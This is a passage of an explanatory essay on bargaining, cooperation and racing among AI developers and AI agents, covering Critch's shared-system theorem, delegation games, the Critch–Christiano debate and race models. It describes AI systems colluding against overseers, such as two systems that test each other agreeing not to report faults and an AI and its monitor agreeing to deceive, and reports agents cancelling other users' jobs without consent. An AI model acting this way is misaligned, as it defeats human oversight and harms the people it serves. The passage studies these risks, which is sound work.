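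A deal can be a Pareto improvement for the parties to it and still leave everyone else worse off. If the developers' projects are safe and useful, outsiders may gain too. If the projects are dangerous, people who were relying on each developer to block the other are in the same position as the owner of the cookies.

The same is true if developers or governments let AI systems bargain for them. Christiano's reasoning suggests that systems able to bargain will tend towards a compromise between their goals. That helps the principals whose goals the systems represent, though how much each one gets depends on the bargaining. It can harm principals who relied on the systems' rivalry. For example, a government might ask two companies' AI systems to test each other for faults. Each system could do better for its own company by agreeing not to report the other's faults if the other did the same.

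Christiano's reasons for comfort don't apply to AI developers. Nobody can erase a company's memory, train it one action at a time or choose its goals. Companies and states plan ahead and deal with each other repeatedly, so they resemble the long-term agents that he expects to compromise, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to end a race.

However, the race meets only some of Drexler's conditions for easy cooperation. There are few leading developers, and they can see each other's successive model releases. But they can hide much of what they do before a release, and an agreement to slow down may collapse if one strong developer refuses to join.

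Private information and promises that nobody can trust, the obstacles Fearon found to agreement between states, also help a designer who wants to keep the parts of a system from colluding. Tools that remove these obstacles, such as the ability to inspect each other's code, might keep AI systems out of a ruinous conflict, but they could also let an AI system and its monitor agree to deceive the people who rely on them. A developer might therefore want to give those tools to the systems that negotiate for it but not to the systems that check its work.

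## Should several principals share one AI or have one each?

Two governments that both want an AI adviser could each build their own and let the two systems negotiate, or they could build one together and agree beforehand how much it should do for each of them. Sharing one system would avoid conflict between two, but the governments would have to settle their differences before switching it on. With separate systems they could postpone that bargain, though the systems might then have to make it for them.

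*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies the shared option. Andrew Critch, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the University of California, Berkeley, imagines two nations deciding whether to deploy an extremely powerful AI system together. If they find it too hard to agree on what it should do, they will deploy separate systems instead and perhaps enter an arms race, which would leave each less time to make its own system safe. Critch hopes that easier bargaining would make joint ownership more attractive.

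### What would a shared system maximize?

Suppose the principals have the same beliefs about how the world works and differ only in what they want. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, every Pareto-efficient policy for their shared system then maximizes a weighted sum of their expected utilities:

w₁E[U₁] + w₂E[U₂]

U₁ and U₂ are the values the two principals put on an outcome, E is the average over everything that might happen, and the weights w₁ and w₂ are zero or more and add up to 1. The version Critch proves also lets the system choose between policies by drawing lots. Colluding parts of one AI system, such as the cookie thieves, would maximize a sum of the same form, but their designer would have no say in the weights, whereas principals who share a system can choose them openly.

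In an invented example, a shared research system can work on A's project, B's project or a joint one. Each private project is worth 10 to its owner and nothing to the other, while the joint project is worth 7 to each. If A and B have weights of 0.5 each, the joint project scores 7 and either private project scores 5, so the system chooses the joint one. It chooses A's project only if A's weight is above 0.7. A and B can therefore bargain over a single number, A's weight, and let the system choose the project.

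The theorem doesn't determine the weights, but B will accept only a weight that gives it more than its disagreement point. The weights also depend on the units in which the principals report their utilities. If B doubled all its reported utilities, the effect would be the same as doubling its weight.

### Betting on who is right

Rival developers usually have different beliefs, for instance about how soon AI will automate research and how hard AI will be to control. Critch's main result is that when principals' beliefs differ, a system that gives each principal's interests a fixed weight misses deals that both would prefer.

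Suppose Alice and Bob share a system that will see either a red or a blue signal, then give a prize worth 1 to one of them or split it between them. Alice thinks red is 80% likely and Bob thinks blue is 80% likely. Each knows what the other believes, and neither changes their mind. If the system splits the prize equally, each gets 0.5. If it gives the whole prize to Alice after a red signal and to Bob after a blue one, each expects 0.8, so both prefer the second policy.

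Critch proves that every Pareto-efficient policy treats disagreements in this way. After the system has observed o, it must choose what maximizes

w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

where P₁(o) is the probability that the first principal gave to o beforehand, and E₁[U₁ | o] is what that principal would now expect to gain, judging by its own beliefs. The system multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that the principal gave to what actually happened. If the principals have the same beliefs, they gave it the same probability, so the relative weights stay the same and Harsanyi's formula returns.

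If Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 0.5, a red signal changes Alice's to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and Bob's to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Giving the prize to Alice now scores 0.4 and giving it to Bob scores 0.1, so Alice gets all of it. If both thought successive signals were independent, three red ones in a row would leave Alice with 64 times Bob's weight.

In Critch's example, a robot decides how to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. They disagree about which color the robot's sensors will report, and each is 90% sure of being right. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever is right, each expects a value of 27, compared with 20 from sharing it. A robot that puts fixed weights on their values can't make this bet. If Alice's weight is between one third and two thirds, it halves the cake whatever it sees. Critch shows that any fixed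 weights leave at least one of them worse off than the bet does.

Diminishing returns make the bets smaller. If Alice and Bob valued the prize logarithmically, as in Drexler's arithmetic, the system would give Alice 80% of it and Bob 20% after a red signal.

The gains from betting exist only in the principals' expectations. Alice and Bob each expect 0.8 of a prize worth 1, so at least one of them is wrong. If both colors are equally likely, the bet gives each of them 0.5 on average, the same as an equal split. In the cake example, it would give each of them 15 on average instead of 20. But they decide whether to sign based on what they expect. By Fearon's argument, two confident rivals may find no division of a prize that satisfies them both, but the same confidence can be a reason to share a system that will reward whoever turns out to be right.

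MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Critch's result, applies this to AI developers. It argues that whether a superintelligent system is aligned with anyone's values matters far more than whose values they are. But developers disagree widely about how difficult alignment is, and a formal way to handle such disagreements might make collaboration look better than racing.

A bet on whether a catastrophe will happen would be hard to settle, because a developer that correctly predicted one couldn't collect its winnings. The two sides would have to bet on an earlier sign, such as the result of a safety test that both accepted in advance.

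### Would the loser stay?

Suppose either owner can leave after the signal and get 0.3 by building a separate system. Before the signal, Bob prefers the bet, which he thinks is worth 0.8. If the signal is red, he gets nothing from the shared system, so he will want to leave. Alice can foresee this, so they have a commitment problem.

The partners could guarantee the loser 0.3. Each would then expect 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, which is still better than an equal split, but the guarantee removes 60% of the bet's gain over that split. If walking away were worth 0.5, only an equal split would stop either from walking away. A bet works best when the partners have poor alternatives, but two leading AI developers have unusually good ones.

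In Critch's model, the principals choose a policy once and the machine carries it out, so the question doesn't arise. Real owners could try to make the choice irrevocable, but then they couldn't correct a faulty system. Critch lists six problems that a workable scheme would have to solve, and the first is that the theorem doesn't account for what each party could get without a deal.

Another problem is that the theorem assumes each principal knows the other's beliefs and has already learned what it can from them. If Alice found out that Bob had seen a test of the signal, she should reconsider her view before betting against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for what he knows. The principals also have reasons to lie. To get a higher weight, a government might exaggerate how well it could do alone. And because nobody can write down everything a government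 wants, the system would have to learn it while the governments tried to influence what it learned.

### Loyal agents in a traffic jam

If each principal has its own AI system, a system can fail to serve its principal, and even systems that serve their principals faithfully can fail to cooperate with each other. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) aim to measure these two problems separately. In a delegation game, each principal hands all its decisions to one agent. Every outcome has a payoff for each agent and each principal, and an agent's payoff may differ from its principal's.

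In one of their examples, two self-driving cars can each take either a motorway or a beach road. A car's payoff is 6 on the motorway and 2 on the beach road. If both take the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. In the simplest case, each passenger's payoff equals their car's.

| | Car B takes the motorway | Car B takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
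| **Car A takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car A takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

The motorway is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each passenger gets 3. If the cars tossed a coin to decide which should take the beach road, each passenger would get 4 on average. But the car that lost the toss could raise its own passenger's payoff from 2 to 3 by taking the motorway. Because it serves only that passenger, it has a reason to break the agreement, much as Bob has a reason to leave after losing the bet.

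Much worse cases are possible. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 100 and the other side gets 0. Perfectly loyal agents that each choose the best reply will both defect and end up with 1 each. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, even with two agents and two choices each, the loss can be arbitrarily close to the whole range of possible payoffs.

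Their main theorem puts an upper limit on L, the amount by which the principals' average payoff falls short of the best available:

L ≤ (4K ÷ n) Σ mᵢ(1 − aᵢ) + r[(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − c)(w* − w₀)] + R

The sum over the n principals is the loss from disloyalty. For each principal, aᵢ is 1 if the agent has exactly the same preferences and 0 if it has the opposite ones, and mᵢ measures how much the principal's payoff varies between outcomes. The constant K depends on how one measures the distance between preferences.

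The square brackets contain the loss from incompetence and failed cooperation. The best average payoff the agents could reach is w*. Their worst equilibrium gives them w₀ if they make no mistakes and wₑ if they do, and c measures how much of the gap between w₀ and w* they close by cooperating. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units. R corrects for agents whose payoffs give some principals more weight than others, and it disappears if the same conversion works for everyone.

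In the first race between two labs, each expected 47.5 if both were careful and 37.5 if both cut corners. If each lab left the decision to a perfectly loyal AI system that made no mistakes, the theorem would reduce to L ≤ 10(1 − c). Systems with no ability to cooperate could lose the whole 10, while systems that closed 60% of the gap would lose at most 4.

Even if each principal has a perfectly loyal AI and the AIs cooperate perfectly, the outcome is only guaranteed to be Pareto-efficient. It may not have the highest average payoff, because the AIs may in effect weight the principals differently than the average does. The principals' interests therefore still have to be weighted when each has a separate AI, and the weights depend on how the AIs bargain.

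In simulations with small random games, Sourbut and colleagues found that the agents' loyalty mattered more than their abilities, probably because coordinating is easy when there are only about ten possible outcomes. They also found that loyalty is much easier to estimate from data than ability. To tell whether an agent is bad at its task or at working with others, researchers have to observe it both alone and in a group.

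### Would loyal AI systems cooperate by themselves?

Critch and Christiano disagreed about this in 2021, after Critch published the post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes*. An agent-agnostic process continues much the same whichever agents carry out its parts. In the post's main story, companies hand their management over to AI systems, and the most automated companies get ahead. These companies trade increasingly with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. They eventually use up resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. Competitive pressure drives the process, so replacing one company's AI system wouldn't stop it.

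Christiano objected that this could happen only if the systems were disloyal. A system that served its shareholders would also automate and trade as fast as it could, but would spend the proceeds on what they wanted. If oxygen was running out, it would work to secure oxygen. An AI chief executive could also tell its board where things were heading and ask for help in preventing it.

Critch replied that the boards themselves would give up these conversations. At first, directors would meet their AI chief executive regularly to correct its course. The meetings would slow the company down, so the directors would tell the AI to act without them. The AI might warn them that its decisions would then suit them less well, but they would tell it to go ahead because "done is better than perfect". Each board would want the others to stop, but they would fail to agree. Critch mentioned antitrust law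 as one obstacle.

Critch and Christiano disagreed partly about what "aligned" means. Critch treated alignment as a matter of degree and thought a system that followed its board's order to hurry was still quite well aligned. Christiano thought that keeping people content with each decision while drifting away from what they really wanted was "a paradigm example of being misaligned".

They also disagreed about how much it costs a competitor to look after people. Christiano thought the cost was tiny. He estimated that if one person saved 95% of their income while others saved 99%, that person's share of the world's wealth would fall by only about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to saving, the loss is nearer a third.) Someone could therefore spend a great deal on human welfare and still keep much of their influence.

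Critch accepted that little would be lost in the long run but worried about the early stages. In his scenario, a group within one society puts efficiency ahead of human values, and the society gains a lead over a rival, which copies the group's methods to keep up. Each step is too small to alarm the leaders on either side, so they never meet to stop the process. Christiano asked why the ruthless group would get ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest for the future. Critch thought that a group with simple goals such as power would coordinate more easily, and that others would invest in it as the quickest way to gain influence themselves.

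Critch put the chance that such a race between cultures would cause human extinction this century at 10% or more. He argued that an extra researcher would do more good working on bargaining than on alignment, because companies already had strong reasons to make AI do what they wanted. Christiano replied that few people were yet working on alignment, and that commercial pressure might not make systems safe enough.

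Delegation games support Critch on one point: loyalty and cooperation are separate, and loyal agents can get stuck in a bad equilibrium. Christiano accepted that a loyal system isn't automatically good at bargaining. He argued that loyal systems would have strong reason to look for a way out, since their principals would want one, and that they would face much the same problems cooperating as people do.

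To escape a race, two labs need an agreement that each can check and neither can profit from breaking. A loyal AI adviser could propose one and might invent better ways to monitor it. But if its lab could gain by secretly cutting corners, a loyal adviser might help with that too. So better advice would solve the problem only if the labs had failed to see the danger or to find a workable agreement.

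### One agent for everyone, or one each?

Today's AI agents give some evidence of how loyal systems behave when their users' wishes conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everybody, called a coordinator, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, usually with 20 runs of each scenario per arrangement, and tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The models could handle every individual request, so any difference between the arrangements should come mainly from coordination.

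In the first setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each wanted a fix accepted before a software release, but there was no time to test them all. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, so an agent had to reschedule a routine patient. In the last, a group made one food order or travel booking, and one member had a special request.

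The table gives average scores for two Claude models, Opus 5 first and Sonnet 5 second. The agents in these teams could message each other.

| Setting | Measure | One agent for everyone | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 64%, 32% | 30%, 12% |
| Software release | Share of the best possible value | 92%, 93% | 81%, 78% |
| Clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | 84.3%, 74.2% | 70.5%, 65.3% |

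In the group orders, the coordinator honored the special request about twice as often as the teams did. When the agents sharing the computing budget couldn't send messages, their scores fell to 7% and 2%.

Many agents did nothing. In the computing setting, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Agents running on the OpenAI and Alibaba models canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Opus 5 agents never did this. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so the group's total could rise while the users whose jobs were cut did worse.

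Communication sometimes failed even when the agents had a channel. In at least 94% of completed group-order runs, somebody sent the special request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had the message in view when it ordered in only 47% to 67% of completed runs. It had often ordered before the message arrived. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better when they couldn't message each other (81.0% against 69.5%), though they could still read shared notes about the patients. When a patient's details came in over several calls and the agents missed the case, the agent responsible usually had all the facts it needed but didn't book the patient in time.

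These failures look more like confusion about who should do what than a clash of interests, and simple rules fixed many of them. Clear instructions to the clinic's agents raised their success rate to 95.3% with Opus 5 and 91.8% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator's. In the computing setting, adding an agent to lead the team and rank jobs by value helped teams of four and eight beat the coordinator. Paliskara and colleagues also reran failed group orders with Opus 5. When they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73.1% of runs honored the request, compared with 45.5% without the block.

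So principals may be able to get most of the benefit of a shared system by keeping separate agents and agreeing on common procedures. But somebody has to be able to impose those procedures, as the experimenters could. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a team leader won't always be available where agents from different users meet. They mention a DoorDash tool that already makes such meetings possible by letting several people's agents add to one group order.

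The scores mostly measure the group's total, which a coordinator can raise by dropping the least valuable request. In the software setting, one successful remedy was to tell everybody the order of priority and cut the last fix on the list. Colleagues might accept that because they work for the same organization, but a rival developer that came last would want compensation or would leave. The coordinator also started with a ready-made task, while real owners would first have to agree on the task's weights, so the experiment shows what a shared system might gain without counting the effort of that bargaining.

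Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar weakness. Agents work together efficiently when one can use another as a tool, with a clear request and result. They have trouble when they must treat each other as lasting equals with different goals and nobody in charge, as rival developers' systems would have to.

### What happens when agents bargain for people?

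Agents do better at simple trades. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents then haggled for a week without consulting anyone. They struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees exchanged the goods. One person's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. People rated the deals at about 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides.

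Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in parallel, without telling the participants how they differed. In two of the four, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer than a Haiku agent did. The median price was $12. One broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

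People with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as equally fair, and of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled experiment, employees' agents traded books. After a five-minute chat, an agent correctly guessed which of two books its person would prefer 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and less because they traded badly. As in the earlier experiment, the choice of model affected the results more than the instructions did.

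Bargains between AI developers would be far more complicated, and their staff would check the terms. But each developer would probably use its own best model to negotiate, so the one ahead in the race would also have the better negotiator. The weaker side might accept a poor share of the gains without realizing it. Sharing a system wouldn't remove this advantage, because the two sides would first have to negotiate how much weight it gives each side's interests, and they would probably use those same models to do it.

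## When do models of the AI race predict restraint?

Rivals can hold back without a signed deal if each expects the others to hold back too and would lose by going ahead alone. Whether they do depends on how much they gain from being first, how badly a disaster would hurt them, and what they can see of each other's progress. Researchers have built mathematical models of the AI race to find which conditions lead to racing (developing as fast as possible) and which allow pacing (holding development to the speed at which safety advances).

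### Why might knowing a rival's progress be dangerous?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) was the starting point for later work. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

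Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − e if a rival succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is its "enmity" towards the other teams. Enmity ranges from 0, when the team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By lowering its safety a little, a team improves its chance of winning, but it also makes a disaster likelier in the cases where it would have won anyway. These effects balance at

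s = µ ÷ (en)

or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. If enmity falls to 0.5, both take full precautions.

The formulas also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. The table shows the chance of disaster in four cases. The higher µ is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

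| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk of disaster is lowest when teams have no information about capability. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, and it sets its safety level at its lead over the runner-up divided by e. If it were more cautious, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1, the winner takes only a fifth of full precautions and runs an 80% risk of disaster. Teams that can't tell how close the race is don't have this reason to cut safety so far.

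Shared information is safer than private information in the case with low enmity and low µ. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, even if its rival is weaker. Adding teams usually raises the risk. It can lower the risk, though, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With enmity of 0.5 and µ of 5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to take risks.

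Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering it by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging projects. But two of their assumptions allow little restraint. Teams choose their safety level only once, so none can reward or punish another's choice, and a disaster is never worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates.

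### When can two firms pace each other?

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Speed ranges from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). The safety threshold rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which may grow as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

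Before a disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate

exp(αA − βB)

Here α measures how much a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β measures how much its rival's capability lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that α is larger than β, so both firms earn more if they advance together. If α is 2 and β is 1, a firm that gains 0.1 in capability earns about 22% more. It earns about 10% less if its rival gains 0.1, and about 11% more if both firms gain 0.1.

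The danger may grow as a race goes on. The effective hazard summarizes this changing danger in one number, the constant rate of disaster that would give an endless race starting from the safety threshold the same value as the actual, changing rate does. The possible equilibria depend on how the effective hazard compares with two cutoffs.

| Effective hazard | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
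| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

A firm that paces develops at speed g instead of 1, which reduces its profit growth by (1 − g)α. If its rival also paces, the firm regains (1 − g)β because the rival's progress takes less of the firm's business. A joint slowdown therefore costs each firm (1 − g)(α − β), compared with (1 − g)α for a firm that slows down alone. The danger is too small to justify even a joint slowdown when it is below the lower cutoff. When it is above the upper cutoff, a leader would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

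For a given effective hazard, a higher β makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that harm each other more by advancing have more to gain from slowing down together. Enmity had the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a team had no way to make its rivals slow down.

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the effective hazard is 0.9. The hazard lies between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1, so both racing and pacing are equilibria. At their discount rate of 3, two firms tied at the safety threshold each get 0.4 per unit of current profit from pacing forever and 0.345 from racing forever. Both prefer that they pace, but neither can secure that outcome alone.

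Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety threshold, with a capability of 0.20, and its rival has 0.10. The leader can race at once or pace until the rival draws level. These are its payoffs per unit of its initial profit:

| What the leader does | What happens afterwards | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Races at once | Both race forever | 0.3448 |
| Paces until the rival catches up | Both race forever | 0.3396 |
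| Paces until the rival catches up | Both pace forever | 0.3699 |

A leader that slows down alone gains a short period of safety but loses its head start. This leaves it slightly worse off if its rival always races, but better off if the rival will pace once they are level. If the leader would learn its rival's intentions as soon as they were level, it should slow down when it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to pace. With a longer head start, it would need to be more confident that the rival will pace.

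The firms can sustain pacing if each paces until the other races and threatens to race forever after that. In the middle range, this threat is believable because racing is the best reply to a rival that races.

Pacing also has to begin early enough. If the leading firm is already far above the safety threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while existing systems remained dangerous. The firm therefore keeps racing, even under conditions where pacing would be an equilibrium from a safer start.

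Faster safety progress favors pacing. Patience also favors it when the danger of a race grows over time, because patient firms give more weight to the greater danger that comes later. In Fearon's model of shifting power, by contrast, patience makes fighting more likely.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that safety advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. *Against racing to AGI* describes a common argument for racing, which is that safety researchers need more capable AI systems both to study and to help with the work. If this is right, pacing would also slow safety down. But the firms in the model care only about their own profits. If they gave any weight to the harm that a disaster would do to everyone else, they would pace in more cases.

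### How long can progress stay hidden?

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so a rival may not notice a broken promise for some time. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, L, between developing a model and deploying it. Only deployed models earn profits, create danger and become visible to the rival. A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival finds out. The rival cannot then erase that lead, even if it starts racing at once.

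Pacing fails no matter how short the lag is when the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, but it can survive any lag when the effective hazard is at or above the upper cutoff. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is below a limit that depends on the danger. We can illustrate the limit by keeping α at 2, β at 1, g at one half and the discount rate at 3, but making the hazard constant whenever the frontier is above the threshold.

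| Constant hazard | Longest lag at which the firms can pace |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A lag of 1 is the time a racing firm needs to add 1 to its capability. If the danger barely justifies a slowdown, even a little secrecy prevents one. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, perhaps by letting an outside evaluator of AI risks, such as METR, work inside the company. Disclosure makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag. The firms still have to expect each other to pace.

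The two economists had already studied slow detection in a simpler model, where a firm that stops can never start again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) opens with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. When asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

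If firms can immediately see each other stop, they will race only up to a limit. Both stop once the danger of further progress outweighs what a firm would gain from it if its rival's technology stayed frozen from then on. That hypothetical gain is larger than the real one, since a racing rival would take part of it. Each firm stops because it knows that the other will then stop too.

That reasoning fails when detection is very slow, because a firm that stops may lose a great deal of business before its rival notices and follows. Racing forever then becomes an equilibrium, and in this model it is certain to lead to disaster eventually. Fast enough detection guarantees that both firms stop at some point. But each would still rather stop second, so they may go somewhat too far while waiting for each other.

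Suppose the firms also suspect each other of being reckless types that will never stop. Fudenberg and Koh show that if this suspicion is strong, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are sensible. With moderate trust, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two sensible firms are very unlikely to race forever. When trust is moderate, better detection can at first make matters worse, because it reduces the downside of waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. A firm that would have stopped unconditionally may then wait instead. Stopping early becomes stable again only when detection is faster still.

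Armstrong and colleagues found that information was dangerous, but in Fudenberg and Koh's model it is mostly helpful. Firms in that model learn whether a rival has slowed down and can then slow down too, whereas Armstrong and colleagues' teams learn how close the race is but can't respond to another team's restraint. Two developers might therefore want an inspector to confirm that both were keeping to an agreed pace, without reporting exactly how far apart they were.

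### Do more firms make the race riskier?

A developer also has to divide its money, chips and staff between speed and safety. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice. In the model, spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that would harm everyone. If a fixed pool of resources is divided among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more dangerous when it arrives.

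In a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. To see how this can be rational, suppose that safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, doom is worth −150 to every firm, and the chance of doom is 50% whoever wins. Winning is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 150 = −25. Losing is worth −75, because the loser suffers in a catastrophe but gets none of the benefit. Every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, but would rather build it than let a rival do so.

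UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers work, connects this result to AI executives who warn of catastrophe while investing billions. They can be sincere in both. Bueno de Mesquita adds that they may support regulation out of self-interest, since rules that bind every firm reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety depends on the market. Where there are few enough firms that AGI is still worth having, extra resources can make it safer, because firms spend some of them on safety. In a larger market, they make it more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore backfire in an industry with few firms. (Reducing the number of firms has costs of its own, including greater market power.)

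A firm can also slow its competitors by credibly committing to caution, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Its rivals then feel less pressure to hurry, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment only works if the firm can't quietly abandon it when it falls behind.

Extra competitors have different effects in different models. Polborn (2025), an earlier paper by one of the same three researchers, analyzes a contest in which a second competitor creates the danger but further ones make the players less reckless. In equilibrium, all players choose the same level of activity, and the most reckless player alone determines which levels are possible. A regulator who adopted this model would worry less about the number of developers than about the one most willing to take risks.

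*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares racing with coordination during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs complete this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that serves their joint interests, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%.

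Labs go too fast because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates for all of them, and because each hopes to win a commercial prize by arriving early. At full speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly risks) by 0.083. Discounting the future and ignoring other labs' losses would explain why a lab refused that month only if it lowered the hazard by 0.0075 or less. Gan attributes the rest of the gap to the contest for the prize.

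These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the contest's share of the difference in catastrophe risk falls from 65% to 44%, averaged over the two orders in which Gan removes the causes.

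The common rule is also very strict. By Gan's formula, extending the takeoff period from 18 months to 69 means cutting the share of computing power that goes to capability research from 50% to less than 0.1%. The cut has to be this deep because the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they do, so halving the share extends the period only to about 22 months. The labs' joint interest in this scenario is therefore to nearly pause capability research and let customers use almost all the computing power.

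If only one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow down only partly, so a voluntary pledge achieves much less than a rule for everyone. In Gan's model, the White House Accord of September 2026, which audits safety but doesn't limit speed, leaves the race as fast as before. If every lab published all its findings immediately, the labs would slow to the coordinated pace. Each lab's discoveries would advance everyone's systems, so no lab could get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. But Gan points out that real releases are late and incomplete, and also reach foreign rivals.

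### Do states have more reason to hold back?

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that the winner would gain a decisive military advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this assumption and argue that it makes racing a mistake. If superintelligence could defeat any army, a nuclear-armed rival might attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of such a system would threaten the state that built it. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people in charge of it could overpower their own country's democratic institutions.

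Katzke and Futerman also assume that states want above all to survive. On this view, a state that races alone faces all these dangers for a victory it doesn't need, so it would rather hold back if its rival does too. They call this a trust dilemma, another name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival gets 0.

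With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. In the stag hunt between two labs, the threshold was 80%. The lower threshold is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. Their optimism depends on valuing a lone victory at only 2. If a government valued it at more than 10, because it wanted dominance or expected to avoid the dangers, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

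Their own example shows how a state could still decide to race. In it, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back. It regards Chinese dominance as no better than losing control, so it goes ahead. If it thought China only 5% likely to build one, it would hold back, even though its own risk of losing control would still be 10%.

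*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, starts from the prisoner's dilemma that supporters of racing have in mind and changes the payoffs one at a time.

| Outcome for a state | As supporters of racing see it | After counting the dangers of a mutual race | After doubting that the winner could dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
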